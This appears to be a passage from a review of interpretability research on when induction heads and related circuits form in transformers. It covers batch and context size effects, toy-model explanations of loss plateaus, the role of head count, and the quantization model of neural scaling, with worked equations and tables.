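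Induction heads probably don't cause this pattern. Every run had 1 billion tokens, so a batch size of 64 allowed about 15,000 updates and a batch size of 512 allowed about 1,900. The larger batch left the model with too few updates to train well. Its induction heads began to form only at update 810, over 40% of the way through the run. This late start may be why large batches produced weaker induction heads by the end. Making induction heads appear in fewer updates is therefore not a good enough reason to choose a batch size.

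### Other circuits may follow a different rule

The formula describes only induction heads, and Aoyama and colleagues leave other mechanisms to future work. Syntactic attention also shifts with batch size, but the behavioural phases that Michaelov and colleagues measured may not follow the formula. Their models trained with smaller updates than Pythia's generally reached these phases in fewer updates, when under the formula they should need more. Their different training text could also explain this.

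The formula also suggests that changing Pythia's batch or context size would shift the token counts at which name-mover heads, suppression heads and the agreement circuit appear, at least where a circuit depends on induction heads, as the indirect-object circuit in Pythia 160M does. It doesn't predict the size of the shift, because the later parts of the circuit could respond to batch size differently.

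## Small models and theories that explain sudden formation

The formula based on batch and context size predicts roughly when induction heads start to form, but it doesn't explain why a model can train for so long without them and then build them quickly. To find out why, researchers have trained tiny models on artificial tasks that call for the same circuit. They mostly trace the delay to parts of the circuit that are useless on their own, so each improves slowly until the others have improved. They disagree more about what sets the length of the delay, and only some of their results bear on model size.

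### A worked example of a plateau

Suppose that a circuit has two parts with strengths a and b, such as a previous-token head and an induction head. Its output is a × b and the right output is 1, so the loss is:

loss = ½ × (1 − ab)²

Training raises each strength at a rate that depends on how much the loss falls when that strength grows a little:

rate of change of a = b × (1 − ab)

rate of change of b = a × (1 − ab)

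While b is close to zero, a larger a barely changes the output, so a grows very slowly, and the same holds the other way round. If both start at the same value, we can follow the product p = ab on its own:

rate of change of p = 2p × (1 − p)

Starting from p₀, the product reaches a given value p after:

time = ½ × ln(p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p)))

With starting strengths of 0.01, p₀ is 0.0001. The table shows when the output reaches 10% and 90% of the right value, in arbitrary time units, for this case and three variations.

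| Parts that have to learn | Starting strength of each | Time to 10% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (the other fixed at 1) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Two | 0.01 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Two | 0.001 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Three | 0.01 | 98 | 100 |

With one part to learn, there is no plateau. With two, the output, which is their product, doubles about every 0.35 time units from the beginning. The first ten doublings only raise it from 0.01% to 10%, so the curve looks flat on a plot. Weaker starting strengths lengthen the plateau but don't slow the rise. A third part makes the plateau 28 times as long, but the rise still takes about two time units. The example leaves out noise, the optimizer and everything else a model learns at the same time, so only the shape of the curve applies to real training.

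### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested whether a real induction circuit behaves like this. Each training sequence has two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model has to give the third image's label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model has to look them up in the context. The model has two attention-only layers, with eight heads in the second.

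Accuracy first settled at about 50%, because the model had learned to choose one of the two labels in the context but not which one was correct. Then the loss dropped, induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

The researchers then repeated the training while forcing chosen parts of the circuit to behave perfectly from the first update, which they call clamping. If the loss still plateaus and then drops, the remaining parts must depend on one another. If the loss declines smoothly, the remaining part can learn on its own.

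| Forced to be perfect | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 updates |
| The attention pattern of one previous-token head | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper drop over about 75,000 updates |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |
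| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 updates |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts of the circuit delay one another. The first attends to the previous token and carries it forward, the second matches the current token to what the first wrote, and the third copies the label to the output. Researchers had often assumed that copying was easy and concentrated on matching. The second row also matters for dating circuits, because many studies measure progress by the attention pattern of previous-token heads, yet starting with a perfect pattern hardly changed the timing here.

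The three parts respond to different features of the data. When the researchers increased the number of image classes, only matching took longer to learn, and when they increased the number of labels, only copying took much longer. Either change delayed the whole circuit. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could likewise delay induction heads in language models, because the model has more tokens to copy.

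The evidence from language models doesn't obviously support this. Hoogland and colleagues trained a model with a small vocabulary, yet its induction heads formed much later than the batch and context formula predicts. Other differences could have outweighed the effect of the vocabulary, but its small size wasn't enough to make the circuit form early.

### A partial solution that helps

The model in the image task can only lower its loss by looking up labels. Language models can usually lower theirs in simpler ways first, and Reddy (2024) shows in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* that learning one of these can help the induction circuit form later.

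The task resembles the previous one. The model gets eight pairs of items and labels, followed by a target item, and must give the target's label. Items are lists of random numbers grouped into classes, and there are 32 possible labels. The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer MLP that picks the label. It can solve most versions of the task either by memorising which class has which label or by copying the label from the context (induction). The solution that first brings the loss close to zero stops the other from developing. More classes to memorise, or more copies of the relevant item in the context, favour induction.

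Accuracy on new classes rises slowly at first and then jumps. During the slow phase, the model learns to pick one of the eight labels in the context at random, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. In all six random seeds, both attention patterns of the induction circuit appear only at the jump.

Reddy first replaced the two attention layers with a model that has three adjustable numbers, and then found that two were enough to reproduce all the effects of the data. One is how strongly each token attends to the one before it, and the other is how strongly the target attends to labels whose preceding item matches it. To explain the jump, he wrote down an approximate loss with these two numbers, here called q and m, and a third, c, for how well the final classifier reads labels:

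loss = ln(1 + (N − 1) × e^(−z) + (L − N) × e^(−z′))

z = c × (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

z′ = c × e^y / (e^y + 2N)

y = m × e^q / (e^q + N)

Here N is the number of pairs in the context and L the number of possible labels. The second term inside the logarithm is the penalty for confusing the right label with the others in the context, and the third is the penalty for confusing it with labels outside the context.

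All three numbers start at zero. At that point, increasing q or m has no effect on the loss, because the classifier can't use the attention layers' output. Increasing c lowers the loss slightly, at an initial rate of (L − N) / (L × (2N + 1)), or 0.044 with 32 labels and eight pairs. As c grows, the third term shrinks and the loss falls from ln 32 (3.47) towards ln 8 (2.08), the loss from guessing among the eight labels. With a larger c, improving the attention layers also lowers the loss. Each layer's effect is limited at first by the other. For example, a label initially gives only about a ninth of its attention to the item before it, so better matching in the second layer has about a ninth of the effect it will have later. Once all three numbers grow together, the loss drops sharply, in what Reddy calls a cliff.

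This account predicts that if the context always contains every label (L = N), guessing among the labels in the context gains nothing and the starting slope for c is also zero. In a test with eight labels and eight pairs, only two of six runs of the reduced model found the induction solution. The other four learned slowly and ended with a worse solution. The full model also learned the circuit reliably only when there were more labels than pairs.

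*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 numbers to describe the training of a small model and finds that three of them grow large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the right label, and one outputs that label. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the induction head emerged in much the same way, if anything slightly sooner. The three numbers correspond well to the three parts that Singh and colleagues found by clamping.

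Reddy notes that the slow phase might be unnecessary in many language models. These models use the same table to convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, which could align the classifier with the labels from the start.

### A partial solution that gets in the way

An early, simple solution can also delay the circuit. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on Markov chains with two or three possible tokens. In these random sequences, each token depends only on the one before. Every sequence comes from a new chain with its own transition probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the sequence itself.

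The best strategy is to count what followed earlier copies of the current token. If the current token is 1, the model has seen i follow it cᵢ times out of N₁, and there are k possible tokens, then:

probability that i comes next = (cᵢ + 1) / (N₁ + k)

If token 2 has followed token 1 six times out of eight in a sequence with two possible tokens, the estimated probability that 2 follows 1 is 7/10. A cruder strategy ignores order and counts how often each token has appeared. When half the tokens are 2s, this gives about 0.5.

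The models learned the crude (unigram) strategy before the better (bigram) one. They began by giving all tokens equal probability. Their loss then dropped quickly to that of the unigram strategy, stayed near it for a long time, and dropped quickly to that of the bigram strategy. The second drop came as first-layer attention settled on the previous token and second-layer attention settled on the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. The loss of a one-layer model never made the second drop.

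To find out whether the unigram stage helped, the researchers trained other models on chains in which unigram counts carry no information. These models skipped most of the plateau and learned the bigram strategy much faster, even when tested on the original chains. The unigram solution therefore seems to delay learning of the bigram strategy.

A simplified version of the model suggests why. It has a matrix for the second layer's matching and a list of weights for how far back the first layer looks. The researchers worked out the first two steps of training by hand. The first step moves the matching matrix in the right direction, but pushes the first layer mainly towards looking at the current token, with less and less weight on earlier ones. Only in the second step, with matching partly in place, does the first layer learn to look one token back. If matching develops slowly, the first layer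 looks at the current token and the second treats all tokens alike, which is the unigram strategy.

The two studies are compatible if an early solution helps when the later circuit reuses parts of it. In Reddy's task, guessing among the labels trains the classifier that the induction circuit also needs. In the Markov task, learning to count tokens shifts the first layer's attention away from the positions it needs. Language models learn word frequencies and common sequences before they form induction heads, but neither study shows whether this early learning helps or hinders induction heads.

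The studies also differ on the order in which the layers learn. In the simplified Markov model, the second layer learns first, though the researchers found less clear evidence of this in the full transformer. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues followed, previous-token heads in the first layer formed first. In the recall experiments described next, both layers learned at the same time. All of these results show a dependence between the layers, but I wouldn't treat any one order as a rule.

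### How sequence length and repetition change the wait

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues calculated how long the plateau lasts. They began with a task that requires attending to a single position in a sequence. The model gets T random vectors, each with d numbers, and must learn both to attend to the last one and to apply a fixed but unknown transformation to it.

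Two quantities describe the training of their simplified model. One, w, is how far the model has learned the transformation. The other, Δ, is how much higher the attention score of the right position is than that of the others. Near the start of training:

rate of change of w = (1 + Δ) / (√d × T)

rate of change of Δ = w / (√d × T)

Both start at zero. At first w grows slowly, because the right vector gets only 1/T of the attention and the rest is noise. Δ doesn't grow at all until w has, since there's no benefit in looking at the right vector before the model can do something with it. Then each speeds up the other. The time it takes to lower the loss by a share ε is approximately:

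time = ½ × √d × T × ln(ε × √d × T)

With d = 64, T = 256 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 4,700 time units. Doubling the sequence length to 512 raises the time to about 10,900 units, 2.3 times as long. If the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence, it gets B times as much attention at the start, and the effective length is T/B. With four copies in a sequence of 256, the formula gives about 830 units, less than a fifth of the original time. Simulations of the simplified model matched the formula closely.

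In a more realistic model, a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer trained with Adam (an optimizer that adapts the size of each weight's change), the plateau grew with T^0.80 instead of roughly T. Plain gradient descent took much longer than Adam to leave the plateau and was more sensitive to the difficulty of the task. These differences are a good reason not to apply the formula directly to language models, which developers normally train with Adam or a similar optimizer.

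Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers on a recall task that needs an induction head. The model gets a list of key-value pairs and then one of the keys, and must give its value. They defined the emergence time as the point where accuracy reaches 5%, and fitted:

emergence time = 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary makes the wait 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it 4.8 times as long. The researchers suspect that the wait grows so steeply with the number of pairs because two attention layers have to learn to focus together, and each makes the growth steeper. That would fit the long plateau in the three-part example above, but they haven't tested this explanation.

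Repetition also sped up circuit formation in this task. Repeating the relevant key within a sequence made the circuit emerge up to four times sooner, and using a few keys more often across the training set made it emerge up to twice as soon. Too much repetition within sequences taught the models to output the most frequent value, a shortcut that fails when each key appears once.

### Why longer contexts speed up language models

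In the training runs of Aoyama and colleagues, as in the recall result, the token count at emergence rose with context size. The two results seem to conflict only on the number of updates, because induction heads in those runs started to form after fewer updates when the context was longer.

In the recall task, a longer sequence gives the model more pairs to search but still only one answer to learn from. A language model learns from predicting every token, so a longer context gives each update more information, and it also contains more repeated pairs.

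The theory of sparse attention is consistent with this. In that theory the plateau depends on T/B, so if the number of useful repeats grows in proportion to the length of the text, the two cancel out and the extra predictions make the circuit form in fewer updates. If the repeats grow more slowly than the text, the search still gets harder, and at some length this should outweigh the benefit of the extra predictions. There is a hint of this in the language-model runs, where the reduction in updates shrank at the longest contexts.

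This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results. A direct test would make the recall task more like language one step at a time, first adding repeats in proportion to the length and then training on every position. Repetition had no significant effect on the emergence point when Aoyama and colleagues held context size fixed, which fits the explanation poorly, although the trend in their few runs was in the direction the theory predicts.

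### More heads, shorter waits

Most of these theories do not include model size. In the sparse-attention formula, for example, d describes the data and T describes the sequence, and the only model has a single attention layer. The best evidence on size comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained their image-task model with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on. They did this for each head in turn, always from the same starting weights.

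Every head learned to solve the task when trained alone, but the sudden drop came later than in the full model, and at a different time for each head. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first and strongest induction head in the full model. The extra heads made the drop come sooner but weren't needed in the end. In the finished model, removing any one head except the strongest made almost no difference, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

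Having more heads probably gives a model a better starting point, both because one of them is more likely to start with weights that suit the job and because several weak heads can add up to a stronger early signal. In the worked example, making the starting product ten times as large shortens the plateau by much less than a factor of ten, from 3.5 to 2.4 time units with two parts and from 98 to 44 with three. This could explain Trott's result that previous-token heads start somewhat earlier in larger Pythia models. The example doesn't predict how much earlier, because it doesn't specify how the starting point changes with size.

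Size can also determine whether a circuit forms at all. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, a transformer with three heads per layer went through four stages as it learned chains in which each token depends on the previous two. Models with one head never got beyond the bigram strategy. These studies mostly use two-layer models, so they offer little evidence on whether deeper models form circuits sooner.

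In Reddy's small model, in-context learning stayed once it had formed, but in an earlier study of a 12-layer transformer it faded with further training. Reddy suggests that larger networks may slowly memorise a limited training set, which would remove the need for induction.

### Skills in order of usefulness

The accounts so far concern one circuit at a time. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory of the order in which a model learns all of its skills, and Tigges and colleagues offer it as a possible reason why circuits appeared at similar token counts in all their Pythia models. (The name has nothing to do with the quantization that makes models cheaper to run by rounding their weights.)

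The theory has three assumptions. What a model learns divides into separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and it has each one either completely or not at all. Some are more useful than others for lowering the loss, and models learn the most useful first. And the frequency with which text calls for each skill follows a power law. For the k-th most common skill:

frequency of skill k ∝ k^(−(α + 1))

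where α is a positive constant. If each skill saves the same amount of loss whenever it applies, then a model that has learned the first n skills has a loss above the minimum proportional to n^(−α). This gives a smooth curve, as in real scaling results, even though each skill arrives in a jump.

Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of updates needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. They also assume that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a model with twice as many parameters has room for twice as many skills. Under these assumptions, size affects how many skills a model can learn but not how quickly it learns each one. A small and a large model trained on the same text should therefore learn induction at the same time, but the small one should run out of room for more skills earlier.

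The prediction is that rare skills take a long time to form and that extra parameters can't shorten that time. For example, if induction took 2 billion tokens under Pythia's training settings, a skill useful a tenth as often would take 20 billion, and one useful a hundredth as often would take 200 billion. A skill useful a thousandth as often would take 2 trillion, almost seven times as long as Pythia's whole run, so no Pythia model would learn it. A small model might also miss the skill that takes 200 billion tokens if it had already used up its capacity, and a comparison of finished models would then show an ability that only large models have.

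Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. One control bit is on, and it selects a subtask. The answer is whether the sum of three particular task bits is odd or even, and each subtask uses a different three. Subtask frequencies follow a power law. Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly. So the mechanism can work, at least on data designed for it.

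The evidence from language is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one, which fits the theory only if most predictions depend on several skills. The researchers also took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose predictions depended on the model's weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, which is close to what successor heads do. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, whereas the theory and the loss curves implied −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but could be compatible with others too.

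The theory fits the Pythia results in one respect, since every model trained on the same text. But frequency can't be the only thing that determines when a skill emerges. When Aoyama and colleagues changed only the batch and context size, on the same web text, the token count at emergence varied twentyfold. Within a single set of training settings, the theory could still hold for the order in which skills emerge and the ratios between their emergence times. But even then, it doesn't explain why the 6.9B and 12B models learned to identify indirect objects more slowly than the mid-sized ones.

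Some of the theory's assumptions are also hard to reconcile with what we know about circuits. It treats skills as independent, but the indirect-object circuit in Pythia 160M needs induction heads, and several Pythia models learned to copy names before they learned to suppress the repeated one. Even a very useful circuit could therefore be delayed until its parts form. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a hierarchy of skills might be more realistic. They also acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice, whereas in their theory extra parameters only add capacity, so the theory assumes that model size doesn't affect timing rather than deriving this.

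*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how overall loss falls as models grow, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with more training steps. The paper compares the theory with an alternative called the Domino model, in which the time to learn the n-th skill is proportional to n when the optimizer is adaptive. With α = 0.4, the value in the artificial dataset, the hundredth skill takes about 630 times as long as the first in the original theory and 100 times as long in the Domino model. If the Domino model is closer to the truth, the illustration above overstates how long rare skills take to learn. The paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes how loss scales, and a test on overall loss can't show whether induction heads or any other circuits appear at the times predicted from their frequency.
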